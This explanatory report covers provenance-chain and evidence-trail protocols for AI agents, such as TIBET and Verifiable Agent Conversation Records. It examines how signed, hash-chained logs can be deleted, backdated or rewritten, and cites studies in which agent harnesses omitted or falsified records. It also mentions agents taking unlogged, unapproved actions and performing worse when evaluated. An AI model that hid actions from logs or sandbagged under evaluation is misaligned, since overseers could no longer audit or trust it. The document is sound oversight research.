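# Provenance chains for AI-to-AI and AI-to-human interactions: design goals of evidence-trail protocols

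## What a provenance chain is and why separate logs are not enough

A provenance chain is a set of linked records that lets someone follow a result back to the request that started it. Each record describes one event, such as a person's request, an approval or a call to a piece of software. Current interest in these chains comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a person or organisation (the user) by calling tools or instructing other agents. If an agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes the wrong database, someone has to find out what happened, on whose authority, and why. An evidence-trail protocol is a common format for the records that should let an outsider answer those questions without relying on any one company's account.

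*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a case that illustrates most of the difficulty. A user asks their agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user receives a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

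### Three histories of one ticket

"Provenance" could refer to three things here. One is the origin of the ticket as a document. C2PA (2025), a standards body for digital media, uses the word this way, for the facts about the history of an image, video, recording or document. Its Content Credentials attach that history to the file and can include the prompt someone gave an image generator. A credential on the ticket would let the user confirm that the airline issued it and that nobody had edited it since, but nobody in the dispute doubts either point.

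The user needs a history of the actions (which agent sent which message, and what the airline's system then did) and of the authority behind them. Authority is delegated when a user passes permission to an agent, or one agent passes it to another. The history should show whether the user's permission covered business class and whether the user's agent was allowed to pass that permission to the agency. In *Trust by design*, Wee (2026) distinguishes static files, for which watermarks and authenticity checks work, from agents, which raise the problem of verifying what a system did and under whose authority.

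Wee treats actions and authority as a single problem, but a complete history of actions may not show which authority each one was taken under. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove this in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. In their argument, one agent works under two delegations at the same time and produces six logged events across a file store (Drive), a chat tool (Slack) and a wiki (Confluence). Conventional logs record each event's actor, action, resource and outcome, and tracing software adds which event caused which, but no field identifies the delegation. An investigator can therefore divide the six events between the two delegations in several ways that fit the logs equally well.

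Mishra and Sharad's printed example contains an error. They contrast a division by trace with a division by tool, but both put the same three Drive events under the first delegation, so the two divisions are identical. The proof still holds because it needs only some second division, and moving the Slack post from one delegation to the other provides one without changing the logs. One delegation can cover causally unrelated events, and a causal chain can run through several delegations. Mishra and Sharad conclude that a system has to record the delegation when the action happens, because reconstructing it later is guesswork.

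### What ordinary logs leave out

Suppose the airline, the agency and the operator of the user's agent each keep an ordinary log. The operator's log lists an outgoing request for a cheap fare. The agency's log lists an incoming request with no mention of price, and an order to the airline. The airline's log lists an order for business class and a ticket issued. Each company can use its own log to claim that it did as asked. The operator's and agency's logs disagree about the request between them, and nothing in either shows which is right. Each company also wrote its own log and could have edited it before handing it over.

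Even if all three logs agreed that the agency's agent chose business class, the user would still need to know whether anyone had given it that discretion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which every participant in a workflow presents a valid identity and passes every formal check, but the final action can no longer be traced back to the person's request. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations said they could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The figure is self-reported, but it suggests that the flight case is ordinary.

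van de Meent and AI (2026), in *TIBET*, find three failings in ordinary logs. (TIBET is a proposed protocol in which each participant signs a record of what it did and why; its second listed author is "Root AI".) The first failing is that logs capture events without reasons or context, so that auditors have to piece together the intent afterwards from circumstantial evidence. Kühlewind and Birkholz make the same complaint about financial systems, where a typical entry amounts to "payment executed", with no clear link to the approval or instruction behind it.

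The next failing is that the chain of records breaks between systems. When an action in one system triggers an action in another, each system keeps its own log, and van de Meent and AI see no standard way of linking them. This somewhat overstates the gap, because tracing standards such as the W3C's Trace Context already carry an identifier from one system to the next. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose to build on these standards, which they write lack information about identity, delegation and the state of authorisation. The flight dispute depends on that missing information.

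Finally, log entries are mostly unsigned plain text, so nobody can verify who wrote an entry or whether it has changed. Van de Meent and AI do not measure this, but in *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen frameworks for building agents, looking for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only an append-only log written by the same software. A language model did the auditing and had to quote file and line for each verdict. A second vendor's model also found no such record and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

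### Exchanges with people and exchanges with machines

Kühlewind and Birkholz want records of an agent's interactions with both users and systems. User-facing interactions are prompts, approvals and requests for confirmation. System-facing interactions are calls to tools and services, and delegation of work to other agents.

The flight example shows why an auditor needs both records. The word "cheap" appears in the user's prompt, while the fare class appears in an order between two machines. The fault is a mismatch between them, so neither record reveals it alone. A user's approval could also clear the agent. The agent might have found no economy seats and asked whether business class would do, and the user might have tapped "yes" without reading. An auditor who saw only the traffic between the machines would miss that approval and wrongly blame the agent.

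### Hashes, signatures and chains

Most proposals build their records from the same few parts. One is the hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 64 hexadecimal characters, and changing a single letter of the input gives an unrelated result. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

A hash depends on the exact bytes, and that causes a practical problem. These two lines contain the same facts:

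```
{"class":"economy","limit":200}
{ "limit": 200, "class": "economy" }
```

The order and the spacing differ, so the hashes differ too. A protocol therefore needs a canonical form, an agreed exact way of writing a record as bytes. TIBET's rules sort the field names by character code, remove the spaces between elements and fix how numbers appear. The draft that sets these rules breaks the sorting rule in its own worked example, which puts the field "erachter" before "eraan" even though the fourth letter "a" comes before "c". A programmer who followed the rule and one who copied the example would compute different hashes for the same record, and each one's software would reject the other's records as altered.

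A digital signature ties a record to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the record's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. In TIBET, the checker rebuilds the canonical form, recomputes the hash, compares it with the stored one and then tests the signature. The checker also needs a separate identity system to link the key to an airline, because a record that carries its own public key shows only that someone with the matching private key signed it.

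In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of an earlier one. If $r_n$ is the content of record $n$ and $h_{n-1}$ is the hash of the record before it, then

$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(\text{canonical}(r_n, h_{n-1})).$$

Here is a chain of three records from the flight case, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Record | Signer | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
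| 1 | User | Book a cheap flight | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | User's agent | Ask the agency for a flight | 3f9a | b207 |
| 3 | Agency's agent | Order a ticket from the airline | b207 | 71ce |

Suppose someone later deletes the word "cheap" from record 1. Its hash changes from 3f9a to, say, e88d. Record 2 still contains 3f9a, and the mismatch exposes the edit. To hide it, the forger would have to put e88d into record 2, which would change that record's hash, so record 3 would have to be changed too. The forger would also need new signatures on all three records, which would require the private keys of the user, the user's agent and the agency's agent.

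That protection depends on having several signers. If one company writes all three records, it can change the first and recompute the rest, and the new chain will verify perfectly. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' permissions from outside the machines they run on, acknowledges this weakness in the system's own log. Such a rewrite can be detected only by comparison with a copy of the original chain's latest hash, kept where the company cannot alter it. One such place is a transparency log, an append-only register that an outside party usually runs. Removing records from the end is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain after record 3 is deleted. For these reasons, engineers call such logs "tamper-evident", meaning that an alteration can be detected, rather than "tamper-proof".

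### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these data and that the data have not changed since, but not that the data are true. The airline's agent could sign the sentence "the customer asked for business class", and the signature would be valid even if the customer had not. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is the published standard for registering signed statements in transparency logs. It warns that signers can make false statements, deliberately or by accident, and that registering a statement proves only who produced it. C2PA likewise says it does not judge whether the history in a Content Credential is "true".

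Dai and colleagues tested this on a working agent. The software that drives an agent, its harness, calls tools for the AI model and also writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it detects only edits made after an entry is written, and there were none.

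A signature also does not prove completeness, meaning that no relevant event is missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a constructed case. An agent's signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, while the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. Every entry in the agent's log verifies. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it did not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the shared account.

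Zhao also proves that better cryptography on the agent's own log cannot close this gap. Suppose that in one possible month, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval and omits it from the log. The two logs are identical, including the signatures. Any check based only on the log must produce the same result for both months, so a check that confirms "every email had approval" is wrong about the second. The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Allowing invented actions would only make the auditor's position worse.

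Omissions also happen with no intent to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per turn, exactly as released. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model again, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one similar reason, the logs of 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5 lacked calls that the model had made, though each log looked complete and orderly. Of 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, and a reader with only the log could not have identified them.

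A second, separately written record does help. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of the traffic between harness and model, outside the harness, and compared it with the harness's log in both directions. On the GPT-5.5 runs, this comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The method does not carry over directly to a flight booking that involves three companies, because no single sandbox contains them all. However, the sender and receiver in each hand-off between companies can both record the same message. If their records disagree, an investigator at least knows which hand-off to examine. Kühlewind and Birkholz, whose design relies on records from every participant, accept that it fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

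### Drafts and standards

Many of these formats exist only as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write a draft, the opinions in it are the authors' alone, and it has no formal status. A draft expires after at most six months unless a new version replaces it. An individual draft is one that no IETF working group has adopted. A "MUST" in a draft applies to people who choose to implement that draft and, as Zhao points out, creates no legal duty. Such duties come from legislation such as the EU AI Act.

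A published standard has been through much more review. The transparency-log architecture began as an individual draft. A working group's draft by Birkholz and colleagues replaced it and had reached version 22 by October 2025, according to the IETF's page for that version. In June 2026 the IETF published the result as RFC 9943 ("Request for Comments", the series in which IETF standards appear). According to its opening page, it represents the consensus of the IETF community, has received public review, and was approved by the IETF's steering group. People other than its authors have therefore examined it and agreed, though this doesn't guarantee that the design is good or that anyone uses it.

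TIBET and the Kühlewind–Birkholz architecture are both individual drafts. In January 2026, van de Meent and AI proposed TIBET for the IETF's standards track as a protocol for "complete provenance chains in AI-to-AI and AI-to-human interactions". They now request Informational status instead, because they say the protocol first needs broader review and more implementation experience. The June 2026 version of TIBET expires on 19 December 2026, and the September version of the Kühlewind–Birkholz architecture expires on 11 March 2027.

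## TIBET: a signed record of what, with what, where and why

TIBET (Transaction/Interaction-Based Evidence Trail) is a proposed format in which every signed record must give a reason for the event it describes. Jasper van de Meent wrote it with a listed co-author, Root AI, and both give their affiliation as Humotica, a Dutch software project. Root AI is Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to the credits of *tibet-core*, Humotica's software for making these records.

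The TIBET draft has three versions, 00 (24 January 2026), 01 (29 March 2026) and 02 (17 June 2026), and 02 appears to be the latest. In June 2026, the IETF's *Jasper van de Meent* page listed twelve active drafts, including TIBET, and no RFCs. Four of the other drafts cover related work. JIS deals with the identity of the people and agents who sign records, UPIP with the integrity of a process, RVP with continuous verification, and AINS with finding agents on a network. TIBET covers only the records and the chain, so finding out whose key signed a record requires JIS.

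### Design goals

In version 00, van de Meent and AI set four goals. Records should travel over any transport, such as web requests or message queues. They should be encodable in either JSON, a common text format for data, or CBOR, a compact binary one. They should also link into chains and include trust scores for the parties involved.

Version 02 keeps the goals for transport, encoding and chains but drops trust scores. Van de Meent and AI add the division of labour with the companion drafts and two principles about what a record is for. "Evidence over enforcement" means a record neither permits nor prevents an action, although software that reads the record may do so under its own rules. "Descriptive, not prescriptive" means a chain holds what happened and in what order, and never generates the next step. For example, a chain may show that an approval came before a payment, but no one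 can calculate from that what comes after the payment.

Separating records from rules lets a bank, its customer and a regulator all read the same chain even if they disagree about what the bank's software should be allowed to do.

### The four parts of a record

Each record has four parts with Dutch names. Van de Meent and AI illustrate them with a loan that an automated credit model approves:

| Part | Meaning | Question | Content in the credit example |
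|---|---|---|---|
| ERIN | in it | What happened? | Approved, amount 50,000, confidence 0.92, and scores for credit, income and length of history |
| ERAAN | attached to it | What fed into it? | The preceding record, version 2.3.1 of the scoring model, and the lending policy for early 2026 |
| EROMHEEN | around it | In what setting? | A live system in western Europe, subject to the GDPR and the EU AI Act, with human oversight available |
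| ERACHTER | behind it | Why? | The score of 0.92 exceeds the policy's threshold of 0.75; no human review, because confidence is above 0.90 |

The record also has an identifier, a timestamp, a type (here "decision"), a state, and the name of the actor, which is the credit model.

This is more useful to an investigator than a log line that reads "credit approved", because the references identify which version of the model to test and which policy to read. The same example in version 00 had a five-word reason and no separate reference to the policy.

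In the example, 0.92 appears in ERIN as the model's confidence, but ERACHTER gives it as the applicant's score and then mentions a confidence above 0.90. If these are two different quantities, the record does not show where the score came from. It is not the average of the three factor scores, which is 0.86. The difference matters because the bank uses the score to decide on the loan and the confidence to decide whether a person reviews it. The oversight policy that excused the bank from human review appears only in the free text of ERACHTER, so software that searched the references for every decision made under that policy would miss this one.

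The link to the preceding record has a bigger problem. That record, made five seconds earlier, contains a customer's question: "What are my account permissions?" Anyone who traces the 50,000 loan back to its origin therefore finds a routine account question and no loan application. Version 00 has the same pairing. Van de Meent and AI presumably wrote the two examples to illustrate the format and gave little thought to how they fit together. But a real chain with this fault would pass every check in the draft, because the checks compare identifiers, hashes and times. A human reader has to judge whether a loan approval makes sense as a response to that question.

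ERACHTER must be a non-empty, human-readable string, so the word "routine" would satisfy the rule. For automated decisions, van de Meent and AI recommend including the rule applied, the threshold, and whether human oversight was available. They call the signed reason "a verifiable commitment by the actor". A verifier can confirm that the actor signed those words, but the signature doesn't show whether they give the real reason. Experiments on AI explanations address that question.

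*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, makes nearly the opposite choice. Its format excludes raw inputs and outputs from the records and stores at most a hash of the agent's reasoning. An auditor would have to get the reasoning elsewhere and could then use the hash to check that nobody had changed it. This protects privacy but limits what a reader can learn from the chain alone. The draft requires a readable reason when an agent hands a matter to a person or a higher authority, recommends reason codes for many refusals, and allows an approval to name the policy behind it.

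### Writing and linking a record

Software that follows version 02 creates a record in five steps:

1. It fills in all the fields except the hash and the signature.
2. It writes the result in canonical form.
3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of those bytes and puts the label "sha256:" in front.
4. It signs that labelled hash with the actor's private key, preferably using a signature method called Ed25519.
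5. It adds the hash and a signature block, which holds the name of the method, the public key and the signature itself.

A payment record links to the approval behind it by giving the approval's identifier as its "parent". Including the approval's hash as well is recommended but not required. Records linked only by identifiers do not form a hash chain, so whoever holds the approval's signing key can change its content, keep its identifier and sign it again without breaking the link from the payment. An approval can have any number of children, but each child can name only one parent, which makes results with several causes awkward to record. The PROV-AGENT system handles this problem differently.

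The parent's hash does not cover the signature block, so it fixes what the approval contained but not who signed it. An outsider could remove the credit model's signature, sign the same hash with a different key, and insert the matching public key. The approval's hash would stay the same, the payment record would still match it, and the new signature would verify. The remaining defence is to check that the key belongs to the actor named in the record, but van de Meent and AI require that check only where JIS identity data are available. Their format must also accept "local" names, which are not guaranteed to be unique. Sharif avoids the problem by computing each link over the whole previous record, including any signature.

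### Checking and correcting a chain

In version 02, the verifier checks the hash and signature of every record, compares each stored parent hash with the parent's actual hash, confirms that no child is older than its parent, and looks for gaps. A gap is a parent that a record names but is missing from the chain, unless someone has declared it "external". The draft defines no field for declaring this.

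TIBET gives conflicting instructions for handling a failed check. In the section on chains, van de Meent and AI require software to report the failure but leave it to local policy whether to stop processing. In the section on security, they require software to reject any record with an invalid hash or signature. Checking a chain includes testing hashes and signatures, so both rules apply when one of those tests fails.

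Corrections never change an existing record, so an auditor can still see the original mistake. If the bank discovers that it approved the loan by mistake, it writes a new record, identifying the approval in a "supersedes" field and explaining the correction in ERACHTER. It also writes a "transition" record to note that the approval has gone from RESOLVED to SUPERSEDED, because every change of state needs its own record.

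The link runs only from the new record to the old one, which is a weakness. The original approval still has the state RESOLVED and a valid signature, so if the applicant shows it to a second lender, that lender can't tell from the record alone that the bank has withdrawn it. The second lender would have to ask the bank for later records, and version 02 has no procedure for doing so.

### What changed after January

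Van de Meent and AI made most of the changes in version 01, where they also moved TIBET from the Standards Track to Informational status. Several of the changes narrow what the format is meant to do.

Version 00 required an "immutable ledger", a store whose contents nobody can change, and relied on it and on signatures to stop anyone from denying a record. But it treated a change of state as an update to an existing record, which an immutable store would not allow. Version 01 made each state change a new record and dropped the ledger requirement, on the grounds that anyone can verify a record from its hash and signature wherever it is stored. Dropping the ledger makes TIBET easier to adopt, since an ordinary database will do, but it also removes the only required component that might have exposed deletions, although version 00 never required anyone other than the operator to run it.

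The original states were CREATED, DETECTED, CLASSIFIED, MITIGATED and RESOLVED, which are the stages of handling a security incident. In version 00 the credit approval has the state CLASSIFIED, meaning that monitoring had sorted it as normal, anomalous or a threat, a label that fits a loan poorly. Van de Meent and AI replaced the scheme with CREATED, ACTIVE, RESOLVED and SUPERSEDED, explaining that the old one had mixed recording events with responding to them.

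Trust scores changed the most. A companion scheme called FIR/A gives each actor a score between 0 and 1, based on past behaviour. In version 00, van de Meent and AI tied the scores to access: 0.8 or more meant full access, and less than 0.2 meant none. Now every party has to compute its own scores, and a score from someone else's registry counts as "an opinion, not a fact". This is meant to prevent "trust laundering", in which a lenient intermediary inflates an actor's score. Version 02 still recommends lower limits on how many records a low-scoring actor may send. Humotica's own software goes further, accepting automatically at 0.7 or above and rejecting silently below 0.3.

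The underlying chain consists of signed statements by interested parties, so Van de Meent and AI go too far when they add that it alone is factual. The score depends partly on how well an actor's stated intentions matched what followed, so somebody has to judge the statements before the score is meaningful.

### Recording how a person wrote a text

Version 02 also introduced a "composition" record, for cases where it matters whether a person wrote something. Suppose a mailing list accepts only posts that people write themselves. Alice's signature on a post shows that her key signed it, but she might have signed text from a chatbot. The composition record describes how the text was produced but contains none of it.

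Alice's writing software records whether characters came from typing, pasting or another program. It can compare her typing rhythm with a stored profile and record how well they match. For each paste, it records the direction, the kind of application at the other end and the approximate length. The record identifies the finished post by its hash, so a list moderator who has the post can match it to the record. Van de Meent and AI forbid the software from recording characters, raw keystrokes or clipboard contents, even as a step towards producing the record.

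In the example, Alice's post is between 1,000 and 2,000 characters long. The software counted 1,731 keystrokes and 57 edits, and her typing matched her profile with a score of 0.93. She also pasted between 100 and 500 characters from Google's AI assistant, Gemini. The moderator can work out that pasted text makes up between 5% and 50% of the post. The range is wide because the record gives lengths only in broad bands, to protect Alice's privacy.

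This could work well for people who want to be open about using AI, but it is much weaker against people who don't. Someone who retypes AI text by hand would not be detected. Van de Meent and AI admit that such text "still presents as typed", even though they describe faking as "expensive and detectable". Retyping doesn't take long either, since 2,000 characters at 40 words a minute takes about ten minutes. Alice could also modify the software, which runs on her own machine, and have it sign whatever she liked. In the same section, they concede that the attribution of pastes is "defeatable-by-effort". Their conclusion that a long series of these records is a "deterministic" record of real human effort doesn't follow.

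### When two programs compute different hashes

The sorting error in version 02's worked example, which puts "erachter" before "eraan", affects every TIBET record, because both fields are compulsory. Of these two lines, only the first follows the rule:

```
{"eraan":[],"erachter":"test"}
{"erachter":"test","eraan":[]}
```

If an auditor's programmers tested their code against the example, their software would reject every record from a bank that followed the rule, and the honest bank would appear to have tampered with all of them. The security section would also require the software to keep the rejections as evidence.

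The rules themselves leave room for choice, so correcting the example would not be enough. They call for the "shortest representation" of a number. For the loan of 50,000 that is `5e4`, which is valid JSON, although most software would write `50000`. For text, they allow any of the escape sequences in the JSON standard, which has more than one way to write many characters, so two programs could write an applicant's name, such as José, differently and cause a mismatch.

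Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, had already settled these details in 2020. Their scheme, published as RFC 8785, adopts the way JavaScript writes numbers and text:

| Value | Forms that TIBET's rules leave open | RFC 8785 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | `50000`, `5e4` | `50000` |
| 0.002 | `0.002`, `2e-3` | `0.002` |
| é | `é`, `\u00e9` | `é` |
| Line break | `\n`, `\u000a` | `\n` |

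Rundgren and colleagues also supply test data for sorting names and a table of difficult numbers, so programmers can check their work before exchanging records. The RFC Editor published RFC 8785 for information, not as an IETF standard, and took no position on its value. It is practical to adopt because several open-source programs already implement it in full and most web browsers contain the main components.

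Sharif requires RFC 8785 and forbids alternatives, because a different scheme would break verification between implementations. TIBET could do the same with a short amendment. Without one, a programmer cannot safely substitute RFC 8785 for TIBET's rule, because the two sort some rare characters differently. For example, RFC 8785 puts a grinning-face emoji before a certain Hebrew letter, and TIBET's rule puts it after. Field names seldom contain such characters, but an evidence format should not rely on their absence.

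### Deleting, adding and rewriting records

To see what the chain protects against, take three records held by a bank. Record A is a loan application, B is the approval and C is the payment. B names A as its parent, and C names B. The bank later wants to mislead an auditor, who receives only the bank's file and applies version 02's checks:

| What the bank does | What the auditor's checks find |
|---|---|
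| Deletes B | A gap, because C names a missing parent |
| Deletes C | Nothing |
| Edits B and signs it again | A mismatch, but only if C contains B's hash |
| Adds a backdated "human review" as a second child of A | Nothing |
| Rewrites A, B and C, using all their keys | Nothing |

With C gone, the auditor sees a loan that the bank approved but apparently never paid out. Deleting C un-records evidence, although van de Meent and AI, in defending evidence over enforcement, write that "Evidence cannot be un-recorded".

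Branching makes the problem larger than it looks in a chain of three. Suppose the approval leads to a payment, an email to the customer and a report to a credit bureau. Each action's record ends its own branch, and the approval record does not list the records that follow it. The bank can remove the report's record and keep those of the payment and email, even if it wrote those two later.

Additions are just as easy to hide. The bank can attach a new record to the side, such as a human review that never took place, without breaking the chain. Van de Meent and AI argue that a fake record's hash will not match the one stored in the next record, but this applies only to a record inserted between A and B. The bank also chooses the new record's timestamp, which only has to be no earlier than A's. The draft recommends rejecting records whose timestamps differ from the current time by more than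 five minutes. This helps only someone who receives the records as they are made, and an auditor who gets the file a year later cannot apply it.

To rewrite everything, the bank needs the applicant's key as well as its own, and version 02 leaves open where a customer's key should be kept. The bank cannsign a new version of A if the applicant signed the original on their own phone. But if the bank's server keeps its customers' keys and signs for them, the bank can rewrite everything, and only a copy outside its control, such as one in an independent log, would expose the change.

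Sharif's format helps expose missing endings. Each session should finish with a closing record, which must contain a hash covering all the earlier records and should also give their number. If the bank deletes only the payment record, the closing record no longer matches the remaining records. If it deletes the closing record as well, the session counts as "orphaned", as it would after a crash. The auditor can see that something is missing but not whether the bank removed it. Sharif also prohibits branches within a session. Parallel work needs its own session, and the parent session has to refer to it, so deleting the parallel session leaves a reference to a missing session.

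None of this stops an operator who writes all the records from producing a new ending with a new count. Sharif therefore recommends two measures but requires neither. At the higher of the format's trust levels, a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, would write and sign the records. A different party, such as an outside auditor, would run a second, append-only copy.

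### Is audit a precondition of action?

According to version 02, TIBET does not prevent or allow actions, and its format lets audit be a "PRECONDITION of action rather than an after-the-fact record". Van de Meent (2026) had earlier made a stronger claim in *Implementation experience*, a message to a group at the web standards body W3C: no interaction can take place unless the parties first declare their identity and intent, and the provenance structure is what "enables the action itself".

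These positions are compatible if one system keeps the records and another enforces the rules. The bank's payment software could refuse to pay until it finds a signed approval in the records. Audit would then be a precondition of payment, but only because someone had programmed the software that way. If the bank could also make payments without this check, money could leave with no record. An auditor who receives a valid chain cannot tell whether the bank had a way to bypass the check.

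Version 00 required software to create a record at the start of any user query, AI decision, data access or call to an outside service. Version 02 lacks that rule, and van de Meent and AI do not mention its removal in their lists of changes. The state CREATED can indicate that an action is still pending, but the credit approval in the example enters the chain already RESOLVED, so the bank could have written the record before paying the money or a week afterwards. Local policy also decides whether a broken chain stops anything, so software can follow the chain rules in version 02 and still act when verification fails. "Precondition" fairly describes how van de Meent wants people to use TIBET, but the current draft does not guarantee that they will use it that way.

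Sharif labels every record by whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. A refusal must have a record from before the action, since one written later would not prove that the refusal had any effect. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires a prior record for every payment, delegation to another agent or other action that changes something outside the system. A further record gives the result and should refer back to the authorisation.

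The label is still only a statement by whoever writes the record, and it can be wrong. In Sharif's own example, the record of a check against sanctions lists is labelled as written before the check, but it gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the check was over. The record's timestamp doesn't show when the record was written, because it gives the time of the event. Sharif offers an optional timestamp from an outside authority, which would prove that a record existed by a certain moment. An auditor could compare that moment with the time of the payment in another party's records.

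### Software and outside review

Van de Meent told the W3C group that the TIBET and JIS software was in production use in 80 countries, with about 33,000 downloads across related components. These are the developer's own figures, and downloads do not show how many organisations keep TIBET records or whether anyone has used one to settle a dispute.

The available code differs considerably from the draft. The documentation of Humotica's *tibet-core*, as of March 2026, shows records protected by a plain hash or by an HMAC, a kind of keyed hash. The same secret key creates and checks an HMAC, so anyone able to verify a record can also forge one. Such a record would not help a customer in a dispute with a bank, since either of them could have produced it. The draft's signatures avoid this problem because the public key can check a signature but not create one.

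A second package, *cortex-core*, does use Ed25519 signatures, but Van de Meent and AI wrote it too, so it is not an independent implementation. Its source file *tibet.rs* signs the fields in the order they are declared, without sorting them. Its records have no field for a parent's hash, and its chain check compares only identifiers, so anyone who holds the key can edit a record in the middle of a chain, sign it again and still pass the check. The code also tests all the signatures in a chain against a single key pair, so it can't verify a chain in which a customer, an agent and a bank each sign their own records, which is the situation TIBET is for. The package may predate version 02, and its description mentions only "TIBET tokens" without naming a version, but a program written from the current draft could not verify its records.

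TIBET appears to have no independent implementation and no outside review. Sharif thanks unnamed independent implementers who built production software on the first version of *Agent Audit Trail* and discovered that it had no rule about when to write a record. TIBET needs the same kind of test. If two teams had written programs separately and exchanged a single record, they would have had a good chance of finding the sorting error quickly.

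## Verifiable Agent Conversations: records held by an independent log

The participants in a TIBET chain sign and keep their own records, so a bank can delete the chain's last record without leaving a trace. Giving a copy to an outsider makes that harder. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format that suits this approach. It records what passes between an agent, its user and its tools in one session, and wraps the result in a signature that a transparency log can check.

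The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft intended to become a standard. Version 00 appeared in February 2026 and version 01 on 31 August. Version 01 keeps the same goals, requirements and record structure, but corrects a contradiction in version 00, which defined numeric timestamps as milliseconds in one place and described them as seconds in another. A program that read seconds as milliseconds would date an event from June 2025 to January 1970.

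### Seven goals

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele set out seven goals for the format:

1. Assure a reader that the recording matches the conversation that actually occurred.
2. Represent the common kinds of agent conversation and leave room for new ones.
3. Use attestation to support claims about how the recording was made.
4. Use transparency logs so that outsiders can audit records later and signers cannot disown them.
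5. Help detect suspicious behaviour, such as unauthorised tool calls, reasoning that contradicts the agent's actions, or an agent that performs worse when it is being evaluated.
6. Give different vendors a common format, into which they can translate their agents' existing logs.
7. Produce records that help to demonstrate compliance with regulation.

Translating existing logs makes the format easy to adopt, and the draft already lists labels for the native logs of several coding agents, including Claude, Gemini, Codex and Cursor. But a translated record can contain only what the original log contained, which works against the goal of matching what occurred. For example, a translation of SWE-agent's log would have a valid signature but still lack the tool calls that the harness failed to record.

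### What the eleven frameworks ask for

To decide what a record must contain, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele compared eleven legal and industry frameworks. They include the EU AI Act, the security rules for payment cards (PCI DSS) and the US government's rules for its cloud suppliers (FedRAMP). The comparison produced eleven categories of requirement, which fall into three groups:

| Purpose | Categories |
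|---|---|
| Describing events | Automatic logging, timestamps, who acted, what kind of action it was, inputs and outputs |
| Preserving records | Minimum retention periods, protection against tampering |
| Using records | Investigating incidents, detecting anomalies, human oversight, reconstructing what the system did |

This checklist is useful, but there is less agreement among the frameworks behind it than the draft suggests. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele write that "all frameworks" require automatic logging, but they cite provisions from only six of the eleven. One of the other five, NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks on machine learning and contains no requirements in any of the checklist's categories. Whether the draft interprets the AI Act accurately is a separate question.

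The minimum retention period recommended in "Verifiable Agent Conversations" would also be too short for some users. The paper recommends keeping records for at least twelve months, which it describes as enough for the most common threshold, but its own table lists the FedRAMP requirement as thirty months, with twelve in active storage and eighteen in cold storage.

### What a session record contains

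A record holds one session, together with the name of the AI model, its provider and, optionally, details of the machine and of the software that made the recording. The session itself is an ordered list of entries of five types. In the flight dispute, the booking agency's record might contain these:

| Entry type | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Text sent to or by the agent | A request for a cheap flight |
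| Tool call | The tool's name and inputs | A search for economy seats |
| Tool result | The tool's output and whether the call succeeded | No economy seats found |
| Reasoning | The model's written reasoning, if available | Business class is the only class left |
| System event | Changes around the conversation | The operator raises the agent's spending limit |

A shared identifier connects each tool call to its result:

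```
{"type":"tool-call","call-id":"c7","name":"search","input":"economy"}
{"type":"tool-result","call-id":"c7","status":"success","output":"0 seats"}
```

Messages can also reference a parent message, and any entry can contain other entries, so an investigator can rebuild a branching conversation. The user would learn from these two lines that the agency's agent did look for a cheaper seat. If the airline had economy seats at the time, the investigator would examine the search tool next.

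Many useful fields are optional, including the timestamp on each entry and the identifier that links a call to its result. A record with no timestamps on its entries would therefore conform to the format, even though timestamps are one of the eleven categories. A bank or regulator that relied on these records would need a stricter profile listing the optional fields that its suppliers must fill in.

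The format also has no standard field to show whether a message of type "user" came from a person or from another agent. In the agency's record, for example, the "user" who asked for a flight is the traveller's agent. A "contributor" field distinguishes humans from AI, but it applies to lines of code in a file, and Birkholz, Heldt and Steele have not yet tested that part of the format on real sessions.

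The format also has no field for the delegation behind an action, and Mishra and Sharad showed that investigators cannot reliably reconstruct that delegation afterwards. Vendors may add their own fields, but two vendors could easily choose different names for the same thing. A larger design may supply this information. The May 2026 draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* suggests using the format for the interaction records in the Kühlewind–Birkholz architecture.

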